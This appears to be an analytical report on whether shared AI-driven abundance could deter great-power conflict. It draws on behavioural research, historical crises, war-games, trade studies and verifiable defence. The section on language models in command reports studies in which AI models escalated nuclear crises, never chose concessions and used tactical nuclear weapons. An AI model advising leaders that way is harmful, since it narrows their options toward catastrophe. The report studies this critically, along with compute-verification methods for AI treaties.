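Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on 25 graduate students choosing between imaginary sums of at most a few hundred dollars. Hafner-Burton and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and argue that people with long experience in a field are less averse to losses, plan further ahead and cooperate more. Lower loss aversion would make the reference point less important. A leader who valued every unit of wealth equally and judged probabilities correctly would gamble at about 56% in all three cases in the thousandfold column, which is safer than 44% but well below 79%.

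Swiss airline pilots and university students played a trust game in which each player could pass money to a partner, the experimenters multiplied it, and the partner decided how much to return. Pilots passed on more than students did when they knew their partners were also pilots, but they showed less trust when playing with students. American and Chinese leaders are less likely than pilots to see each other as colleagues. Experience also transfers poorly between tasks, and nobody has experience of dividing a thousandfold expansion of wealth. Expert players of the board game Go beat novices easily at Go, but only narrowly at a related game on the same board.

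Experience can also make people overconfident. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 5,000 experts who tended to be too sure of the precision of their estimates. If a leader has an even chance of winning but believes it is 80%, even requiring a 79% chance will not deter him.

Other experiments have found smaller differences between politicians and everyone else. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported giving decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The risks these politicians took depended strongly on whether a choice was framed in terms of gains or losses. They were also more reluctant than other people to abandon a failing course of action.

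The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compiled experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded in significantly different ways in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7%), according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (2022), which found that this result survived many robustness tests. Elite samples are often small and can miss real differences, so the result does not prove that the groups think alike, but it makes it harder to assume that leaders are immune to the framing effects found in other people. Kertzer's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many gaps in political attitudes to "basic compositional differences" between elites and the public, not to expertise.

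One experiment suggests that leaders may refuse a share that would make them much richer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Brad LeVeck and colleagues reported in 2014 that 102 policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience, rejected low offers more often than students or the public did. Experienced negotiators might likewise refuse 10% of the larger total, however rich it would make their country. But the game's stakes were small, and rejecting a real offer of that size would cost far more.

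Other research studies ambiguity, or uncertainty about the odds themselves. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mixture they don't know. Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti found a similar dislike of unknown odds among policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. This supports Drexler's argument, because he expects the odds of winning an AI race to remain unknown. But nobody knows the odds that a rival will secretly break an agreement either, so a leader who dislikes ambiguity may distrust both racing and making an agreement.

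Hafner-Burton and colleagues give an extreme example of how officials can respond to a small risk. After the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. A government that applied this rule to the risk of cheating on an AI agreement would never sign one, however good the inspectors were.

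The same administration later became more willing to negotiate with North Korea. Hafner-Burton and colleagues compare its responses in 2002, when most senior officials were new to the issue, and in 2006, when they had already been through one crisis. They argue that experience explains the change better than exhaustion from the war in Iraq, which might have made officials less aggressive but would not have led them to negotiate more. Two crises under one president are at most weak evidence for this explanation.

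### Leaders' backgrounds and the use of force

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, studied the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start military disputes and wars. The proposed explanation is that military service makes leaders familiar with force but only combat teaches them its dangers, while rebels who reach high office have already risked their lives for power and won. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, found that former rebels were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

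Jeff Carter and Charles Smith combined leaders' backgrounds, psychological traits and politics into a single measure of willingness to use force. The most hawkish leader has about a 6% probability of starting a conflict, compared with about 3% for the most dovish, so even hawks refrain most of the time. Some of the difference may reflect the circumstances that brought each leader to power, since a country that expects war may choose a soldier.

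Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, conclude that life experience profoundly shapes how much risk a leader will take. Serwer (2016), reviewing their book in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, thought nobody should have needed proof that leaders matter. But Drexler's model gives each power one fixed attitude to risk, while an election or a leader's death can suddenly change a country's attitude. Information alone does not determine whether leaders take a risk either. Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues write in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* that the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but held very different beliefs about it; only the Bush administration invaded.

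### Japan in 1941 and Cuba in 1962

Japan's attack on the United States is a well-known example of a gamble driven by fear of decline. In July 1941, after Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which had come from America. Japan had roughly two years' supply in reserve. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, told an imperial conference in November that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within a few years if it waited.

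Japan's leaders had good reason to expect defeat. In the summer of 1941, young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo, then army minister, dismissed the result as a paper exercise.

This fits the bottom row of the table, because Japan's leaders compared a settlement with the empire they thought they should have. But it does not prove prospect theory, since a state without that bias might also attack before a shift in power makes its position hopeless. The case is more directly relevant to Drexler's argument because the gains from peace did not deter leaders who could not foresee them in 1941. Peaceful growth turned out to be worth far more than the conquests, and by the late 1960s Japan had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world without an empire.

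In Cuba in 1962, both sides drew back. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles there, partly to protect the island and partly to offset the United States' large lead in weapons that could reach the other country. When President John F. Kennedy found out, many of his advisers at first favoured air strikes. He chose a naval blockade instead, and later put the odds of war between one in three and even. After Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane on 27 October, he held off retaliating. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

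Kennedy was facing a loss in the Cuban missile crisis, so prospect theory might have predicted a bolder gamble. The settlement helped by letting each leader avoid an obvious defeat. The Soviet missiles were removed from Cuba, and Khrushchev could say that he had saved the island from invasion. Both leaders were also afraid, and they settled without being promised great wealth. The crisis is therefore better evidence that leaders avoid catastrophe than that they would give up a lead in exchange for abundance. The peaceful outcome was also partly luck, because the Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons.

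### Crisis games about advanced AI

Researchers use role-playing games to study crises over superintelligence because none has happened yet. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that began in Britain, teams play governments and AI companies over several years of technical progress. Its developers drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games and, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), found that companies usually raced each other, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. A fear of loss would produce this behaviour, although the facilitators were recalling patterns from games with different players and rules.

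TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players chose the export ban, but the moderator judged what its consequences would be.

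The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises in which players advise the American president. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), six groups learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already built such a system and asked for government support. Players who thought the first to build it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The players' beliefs about the technology thus mattered at least as much as their appetite for risk, which supports Drexler's emphasis on preparing good analysis in advance.

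RAND says these exercises are for exploring poorly understood problems. According to a companion report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), each lasts two hours, has ten to 16 players and needs no preparation, which makes it practical to repeat them with busy people. Girven, also of RAND, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Those sessions were about responding to AI incidents, not about whether to race.

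Role-play can reveal options that planners have missed and information that officials would need in a crisis, but not how often real leaders would choose war. If governments attack in five games out of ten, the designers may have made attacking look attractive, and the players don't face the real deaths a war would cause. A two-hour game also gives players little chance to enjoy the benefits of peace, so abundance may seem less valuable than it would be in real life.

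Surveys avoid the influence of a moderator but measure opinions instead of decisions. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The question did not cover what they would want if China refused to slow down. Officials are harder to survey because, as Hafner-Burton and colleagues note, elites are busy and reluctant to reveal how they make decisions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) reports that participants at a meeting it convened, who included two members of Congress, broadly agreed that advanced AI could threaten global stability. But people who accept an invitation to discuss the risks of AI are likely to be worried already.

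### Language models in command

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with AI. Three language models led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, each choosing its moves without knowing what its opponent would do that turn. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

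Without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it won 75% of its games, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale of 1,000. This resembles the willingness to gamble when a loss seems certain. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

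The design of such a test can greatly change the result. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. In crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Telling them that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for three of the eight. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of crisis prompts, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model would usually recommend.

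NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports a game about Taiwan in which the human team raised the stakes while the AI team played defensively. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés, and NSI relied on the attachés and outside experts to judge whether it behaved plausibly. Their judgements can show that the AI was convincing, but not that Moscow would have made the same moves.

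Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human leaders. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Their behaviour is more useful as evidence of how they would advise leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues note that models may still shape the options those people see. If a model never proposes a concession, a cautious leader may not realise that one is available.

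### Who reaches power and who pays for failure

The people who would make these decisions are not a random sample. If 1,000 founders each stake their company on three even-odds bets, about 125 will survive, and each survivor will have seen every bold bet succeed. Politics may select people in a similar way, since a cautious person is less likely to lead a rebellion or run for president.

Large prizes can also favour people who overestimate their chances. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite a model by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler in which overconfidence persists if the contested resources are valuable enough compared with what people lose by competing for them. Abundance would make the resources much more valuable, so the wealth that gives a cautious leader a reason to share could also help overconfident people gain power.

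In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, and most willing when they thought their opponents were especially threatening. The experiments concerned American parties, but they give little reason to expect restraint from a leader who could lock out a hostile country.

Leaders can also care more about their own survival than about their country's prospects. Suppose a president would have a 30% chance of staying in power after accepting a settlement, would certainly stay after a victory, and would certainly lose power after a defeat. A president who cares only about staying in power does better by fighting on whenever the chance of victory exceeds 30%, however rich the settlement would make everyone else. Guarantees of safety and a comfortable retirement might do more to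 make a settlement attractive to such a leader than another doubling of national wealth.

Company heads have different incentives. A chief executive paid in share options gains a lot if the company's value rises tenfold, but loses only the options if it falls to zero. Investors can spread their money over several companies, so they may want each one to take risks that would be reckless for a country. If the gamble harms people outside the company, they bear most of the loss. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, regulators can stop a project, and a company has no army to seize a rival's share.

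A head of state commands an army, but has to consider retaliation against the whole country and usually hears from more people who can object. Heads of state and company leaders may not decide separately, though. In RAND's scenario, the company had already crossed the threshold when it asked for help, so the players advising the president had to respond to a gamble the company had begun.

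## Statistical studies of trade and war as a precedent

The argument that conquest is no longer profitable long predates proposals to share the wealth from AI. The British writer Norman Angell made the best-known version in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He thought modern wealth depended so heavily on credit that a conqueror who seized a rival's property would destroy the confidence that made it valuable and damage the conqueror's own economy. As evidence, he noted that investors paid 96 for the 3% government bonds of Belgium, which could barely defend itself, and only 82 for those of powerful Germany. He reasoned that investors would have preferred the German bonds if wealth needed a large army to protect it.

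Four years later, Europe went to war. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that Angell had called war irrational, though people often mock him for having called it impossible, and that he blamed common but naive beliefs about how nations gain from power. The First World War fits his view that war is unprofitable, since Britain and France won and came out deep in debt. But it refutes the hope that trade and a good argument will together keep the peace, because Britain was Germany's largest export market and Angell's book had been a bestseller. The incentives Drexler describes also change only if leaders understand them in advance, and Angell's experience suggests that publishing the argument is not enough.

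Angell was also too sure that conquest could not pay. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied military occupations, including Nazi rule in western Europe, and found that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from modern industrial countries. An automated economy might be even easier to exploit because robots don't go on strike, though the losing side could wipe their software before surrendering.

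### How trade might keep the peace

The simplest reason to expect trade to prevent war is that war interrupts trade, so both sides have something to lose. Markets can also carry information. A government that threatens war frightens investors, and if it accepts the losses, its rival learns the threat is serious without fighting. This eases the problem of private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war.

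Trade also gives some people a reason to lobby for good relations. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling chips to China. But lobbying has limits. In December 2026, senators questioned Huang about the smuggling of American chips into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Political scientists usually test these ideas by looking at pairs of countries in each year and checking how the amount they traded relates to whether they had a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat or show of force to a full-scale war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett did this in the 1990s, first for 1950 to 1985 and later for a period starting in 1885. They measured trade between two countries as a share of each one's GDP and used the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to start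 a dispute. Pairs with more trade had fewer disputes, even after Oneal and Russett allowed for democracy, alliances, distance and relative power.

Erik Gartzke argued in "The Capitalist Peace" (2007) that earlier studies of trade and war had missed the more important economic causes. Using data from 1950 to 1992, he added measures of economic development, similarity of foreign-policy interests and how freely money could cross borders. Countries with open financial markets fought less, and democracy no longer had a significant effect. Allan Dafoe disputed the finding about democracy in 2011. He found that its effect returned once he changed how the analysis handled time, region and missing data.

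In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about trade. In data from 1870 to 1938, countries with extensive trade ties had more disputes with each other, whether or not they were equally dependent on each other. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because Barbieri measured dependence as a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as trade with that partner relative to GDP. Suppose one country's trade with a neighbour is 5% of its GDP and half of its total trade, while another's is 10% of its GDP but only a tenth of its total trade. The first country is more dependent by Barbieri's measure, and the second is more dependent by Oneal and Russett's.

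### What else could explain the peace

Hostility reduces trade, so when countries that trade little fight often, the low trade may be a result of their rivalry rather than its cause. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) finds that armed conflict and hostility over trade both cut commerce substantially, while routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect. It estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

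Other factors, such as distance and alliances, affect both trade and war. Neighbours trade a lot and also have borders to fight over, so an analysis that leaves out distance, as Barbieri's did, can make trade look dangerous. Allies trade more and fight less. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an earlier estimate that NATO membership raises long-run trade between countries by 12% to 27%.

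Nuclear weapons may be the hardest factor to separate from the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, yet they did not fight each other directly during the roughly 45 years of the Cold War. That suggests trade is not necessary for peace between nuclear powers, but one case is not enough to establish what kept the peace. With a 3% risk of war each year, they would still have had about a one-in-four chance of avoiding it for 45 years. Researchers have far more data on smaller disputes, but those may have different causes.

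### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) proposes a reason why globalisation has not brought more peace. In its model, wars start because of the private information that Fearon described. If both sides would lose a lot in a war, they have good reason to settle. If they would lose little, they bluff harder and sometimes end up fighting.

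Two countries that trade with each other have more to lose from a war between them, but less if they can also trade with other countries. For example, a country that would lose 20 units by fighting its only supplier might lose 5 if it could buy most of the same goods elsewhere, so it would make fewer concessions to avoid a war.

The three economists tested this on nearly 224,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. They measured trade four years before each possible conflict, so that the results were less likely to reflect the effect of fighting on trade. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the estimated chance of a military conflict in 2000 was 4.46%. It would have been 4.81% if trade between the two countries had been at its 1970 level, and 3.41% if only their openness to the rest of the world had been. Reversing both changes gives 3.67%, so three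 decades of globalisation had raised the estimated risk by about a fifth.

Martin and colleagues found that the harmful effect of openness to global trade held up in most of their checks, but the peaceful effect of trade between two countries was less certain. It was significant only at the 10% level in their main analysis and disappeared when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. They attribute this to poor records of trade between enemies. The effect returned when they isolated changes in trade that the pair's own disputes could not have caused, such as those that followed European tariff cuts for poor countries.

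For that last method, they had to leave out the countries that had granted such tariff cuts, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. They also found that trade had extremely small effects on countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, so even if the study is right about neighbours, it provides little evidence about the two powers that matter most to Drexler's argument.

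Other research summarised by the Cato Institute finds that openness to the world reduces conflict, because countries prefer peaceful trading partners and a war with one country can damage trade with others. Martin and colleagues, however, found that a conflict significantly raised the cost of trading with the opponent but not with other countries. If they are right, a country with many other trading partners has less to lose from a war.

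### A newer estimate and what reviews have found

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate cause from effect more cleanly in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*. They used data from 1962 to 2014, when air freight became much cheaper relative to shipping. This helped some pairs of countries far more than others because of geography. Goods sent by sea from Lithuania to Iraq travel about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper flights made little difference to them.

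Doubling trade between two countries reduced their chance of militarised conflict by roughly 30%, according to a CSIS article co-written by one of the study's authors. The study got a similar result from the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia. More trade also made governments less likely to see each other as strategic rivals. The risk fell most in East and Southeast Asia, so this study is more encouraging than the previous one for relations with China.

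A 30% reduction is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee peace. Two countries with a 1% chance of conflict each year would still have a 0.7% chance after doubling their trade. The estimate is also an average over many pairs of countries, few of which were competing to dominate the world.

Literature reviews generally suggest that trade goes with peace. In *Economic Diplomacy and Economic Security*, Van Bergeijk and Moons (2010) combined the t-values of earlier studies. They found a highly significant relationship between trade and international politics, especially for imports, in which less trade went with more conflict. But a t-value measures how clearly a result stands out from chance, not the size of the effect, and pooling studies cannot remove a bias they share.

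The theory is less settled than that result suggests. Barbieri and Schneider (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, noted that recent formal models predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, or in one case make it worse, even though much of the empirical work found a direct relationship. *Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war*, a review of studies from 1977 to 2022, argues that researchers have neglected the conditions that change the effect. Relative size may be one of them. Hegre (2004), in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict*, used a theoretical model to support the view that trade reduces incentives for conflict, most clearly between countries of similar size. The United States and China would be such a pair, but few of the countries that depend on them are similar in size to either.

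### Expected trade and expected exclusion

Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues that these studies measure the wrong thing, because how much a dependent state expects to trade in future shapes its decisions more than how much it trades today. In his theory, dependence gives a state a reason for peace if it expects its suppliers to stay open, but a reason to fight before it grows weaker if it expects them to cut it off.

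Suppose trade is worth 100 to a state while it lasts, losing it would cost 60, and a war is worth 20 on average. If the state puts the chance of continued trade at p, peace is worth 100p − 60(1 − p). Peace is worth more than war only when p is above one half, but today's volume of trade is the same whatever p is. One of Copeland's main cases is Japan, which attacked in 1941 after losing its American oil.

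The theory applies naturally to abundance, which is also only an expectation. In Drexler's model, a power with 0.5 today might expect a share of 500, which would give it a strong reason to wait. But suppose it becomes certain that its rival will shut it out and leave it with 0.5. Attacking now would give it 90% of the future total if it won and leave it with a tenth of its present holdings if it lost. With logarithmic utility, it would need a 70% chance of winning to justify an attack if the future total were 1.5, but only a 24% chance if the total were 1,000.

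Even a power that is not certain of exclusion might attack. With an even chance of winning in the richer case, it would attack unless it thought it had at least a 38% chance of getting its promised share. It would no longer have reason to attack at those odds if the attack would destroy the growth, because victory would then bring only 90% of today's wealth and the power would need an 80% chance of winning. Abundance can therefore make a state less likely to attack if it expects a share and more likely to attack if it expects to be excluded. This is another form of the commitment problem, but it can arise whenever a government has lost hope of getting its share, even if no power is about to overtake another militarily.

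### Chips, rare earths and dependence as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how states can use economic ties to coerce other states. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut off an opponent. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, with strong American backing. Trade can therefore benefit a country while also making it easier to coerce.

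The United States and China have each restricted exports that the other needs. In 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets for missiles and electric cars. In October, it announced controls on five more, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese material. American governments had long claimed similar reach for their chip controls.

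Both sides then drew back. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs American export controls, suspended for the same period a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China with case-by-case review. This looks like mutual dependence working as its defenders hope, since each government could hurt the other and both made concessions.

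But the truce is still temporary. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The pause never covered the licences for the first seven rare earths, which remain in force. China also suspended until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept its ban on sales to the American military, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

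New US limits on the chips that Chinese companies use abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were friendly in public but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

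Under Copeland's theory, these short extensions do little good. A company deciding whether to build a chip plant or a rare-earth refinery has to plan years ahead, so a two-month pause gives it good reason to prepare for supplies to stop. Each country is therefore likely to look for substitutes. Having them would make it harder for the other to coerce, but would also leave it with less to lose from a break. CSIS accepts that rivals can exploit dependence, and it sees a case for narrow measures to protect particular supplies. But it objects to cutting trade across the board, which Feng and colleagues estimate would on average make conflict more likely.

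### When integration drives countries apart

The economist Danny Quah (2024), in *Economic Principles for A New World Order of Multipolarity and Multilateralism*, doubts that economic ties still hold countries together. The International Monetary Fund estimates that a fragmented world economy could cost 7% of global output, but national governments do not try to maximise global output. Trade changes prices, and the people whose products become cheaper lose jobs and factories even when the world gets richer. Many Western politicians now see a break with China as a benefit to their countries.

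On Quah's account, this can happen without any hostile intent. American politicians made similar complaints about Japan in the 1980s, when it was a democracy and a close ally, but nobody accused the Soviet Union of taking American jobs. He warns that Vietnam, India and Mexico may face the same resentment if they succeed in replacing China as suppliers. His evidence comes largely from political debate, and raising tariffs is far less serious than starting a war. Still, he gives good reason to doubt that voters will welcome everything that makes their country richer on average.

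AI could provoke the same reaction among office workers. If a foreign company's AI did a country's accounting for a hundredth of the price, people who pay for accounting there would gain, but accountants would lose their jobs. A much richer country could easily afford to compensate them, but governments often didn't compensate workers who lost out to Chinese imports, even though they could have compensated many of them. Some states might therefore reject a share of the abundance from AI even if a rival offered it sincerely.

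### How far the comparison with AI abundance holds

Countries that trade lose access to each other's goods if they fight. AI abundance might weaken this restraint on war, because if automated factories and good substitutes let each power make nearly everything at home, neither would need the other's goods. Suppose cheaper domestic production cut trade between two countries to an eighth of its present level. If the 30% estimate also worked in reverse, their risk of conflict would nearly triple. This is a rough extrapolation, since the estimate comes from a study of growing trade.

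Self-sufficiency would also remove a motive for war. A country that made its own chips and magnets would not have to fear an embargo, so it would have no reason to seize a supply before losing it. On Copeland's theory, such a country might be safer even though it traded less. Self-sufficiency could therefore make war more or less likely, and the trade studies cannot show which, because none includes a country that could produce almost everything it wanted.

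Drexler's argument depends on the growth that each power expects and fears to lose, rather than on trade. If trade made each power a further 20% richer, that would add only 0.18 units of logarithmic utility, compared with 6.9 from an equal share of the thousandfold expansion. A war that stopped the expansion would therefore do far more harm than one that only stopped the trade. However, while there is good evidence that war stops trade between the two sides, there is no comparable evidence on whether a war over AI would stop the expansion or only decide who owns it.

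The studies support a more general point that Drexler needs, that governments can become less likely to fight when they would lose more by fighting. They also suggest that the effect is moderate and depends on who would bear the losses and whether they could find substitutes. The two leading powers still depend on each other for chips and minerals, and both are trying to end that dependence. The riskiest period may come before either succeeds, while a power still needs its rival's supplies but no longer expects to receive them.

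## Engineering and arms-control evidence on verifiable defence

A country that could make everything it wanted might still lose its power stations to hackers or its people to an engineered disease. Drexler therefore wants rivals to use part of their new productive capacity to build defences that the other side can inspect. Nobody has built defences on the scale he proposes, so the evidence comes from smaller systems, engineering studies and old arms treaties.

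### Drexler's plan for defence

In section 32 of his 2019 report, Drexler proposes to start with simulated design contests in which some AI systems invent attacks and others invent defences. He would give the attackers unrealistically good technology and the defenders far more equipment. Defences that still won comfortably should also beat any weapon that someone could really build. The defenders would then deploy the winning designs before a threat appeared.

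After that, surveillance would track what people could physically do, regardless of their intentions. A group without a laboratory can't make a virus, so the watchers would need only a reliable upper limit on the harm each untrustworthy party could cause. Drexler admits that crude defences might require strict limits on what people could own, and hopes that better designs would allow milder ones.

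Drexler expects the defenders to win by deploying many more weapons than the attackers. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy similar amounts. Suppose an interceptor has a 30% chance of stopping an attacking drone. If 1,000 drones face 1,000 interceptors, 700 get through. If they face 10,000, and each interceptor's chance is independent of the others, only about 28 do. The interceptors are no better, and each may even cost more than a drone. But the ten-to-one ratio lasts only if the attacker doesn't build more drones, so the plan needs a limit on attack drones and a way to verify it.

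Drexler doubted that people could agree on the values of a benevolent AI in charge of the world, or trust it, and his own plan can be tested against the same doubts. Physical security requires less agreement, because governments that disagree about religion can agree that they don't want to be bombed. But it still requires trust, because a country that began building a worldwide shield on its own might provoke a pre-emptive attack, as Drexler expected an attempt to install such an AI would. This is why his later essays call for rivals to deploy their defences together.

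### When defence looks like attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when a state cannot tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are hard to tell apart | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm for attack and fear each other | A dilemma remains, but states can often be safe without endangering others |
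| Weapons are easy to tell apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors have an advantage | Most stable: states can buy safety without frightening anyone |

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler claims that AI can move the world from the most dangerous of these cases to the most stable. AI weapons are currently closer to the most dangerous case, because a drone that patrols a border can usually cross it, and a software update can change its targets overnight. Designers could make defensive weapons visibly different from offensive ones by fixing interceptors to the ground or giving them batteries that last five minutes.

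Cyber operations are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A government threatens nobody by repairing its own software, but if it breaks into a rival's network to read the rival's plans, it can use the same access to shut the network down. Attackers also have an advantage when their targets repair flaws slowly.

Masks, air filters and vaccine stockpiles are some of the clearest examples of harmless biological defence, but a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses to test vaccines could also make weapons. Offence probably has the advantage for now, because an attacker needs to release a contagious disease in only one place, while defenders have to protect people everywhere. Even a purely defensive system can look like part of an attack, as missile defence does when it could protect a country that strikes first from retaliation.

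### How spending changes the balance

These classifications can change as both sides invest more. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that growing investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, ten guards on a long border leave gaps that ten raiders can slip through, but a million guards leave no gaps, even against a million raiders.

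A small calculation shows how the same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can break in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

If the attacker and defender are always equally good at finding flaws, the attacker's chance of getting in rises from 9% when each finds 1% of the flaws to 94% when each finds half, then falls back to 9% when each finds 99%.

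AI should help both sides search for flaws, so this supports Drexler's long-run hopes for secure software. But the world could spend years near the middle of the curve, which adds to the worry that defence may come last. The calculation also assumes immediate repairs, whereas a hospital may install a fix months late. Biology may follow a different curve, because a program has a limited number of flaws but an attacker can choose among a vast number of possible pathogens. Air filters, which work against many pathogens, may therefore be a better investment than a separate vaccine for each.

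### Checking a data centre without seeing its model

Limits on weapons or AI projects require inspection, but inspection can expose secrets. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes structured transparency to release only the information an agreement needs. The tools he lists in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* include automatic redaction, limits on the questions inspectors can ask, access that expires, and permissions that need several parties' consent. He also thinks some secrecy helps keep the peace. For example, a country may feel safer, and so be less inclined to strike first, if its rival can't locate its missile submarines.

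Suppose countries A and B have banned training runs above a certain size. A says that one of its data centres spent March answering customers' questions and training a small, permitted model. B wants proof, but A won't let B see the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a method that could settle the matter, based on a longer study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). In this example, it would work as follows:

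1. Inspectors from both countries count the chips and make sure that every data cable passes through equipment that both sides have examined.
2. As the chips work, this equipment turns each batch of code, data and results into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. B receives the strings. It can't reconstruct the model from them, and A can't alter the records later without producing different strings.
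3. In April, B picks some strings at random, and A brings the matching records to a neutral data centre that the two countries guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the strings, repeat some of the work to see whether it gives the same results, and add up the computing in each training run.
5. B learns only whether any run broke the limit.

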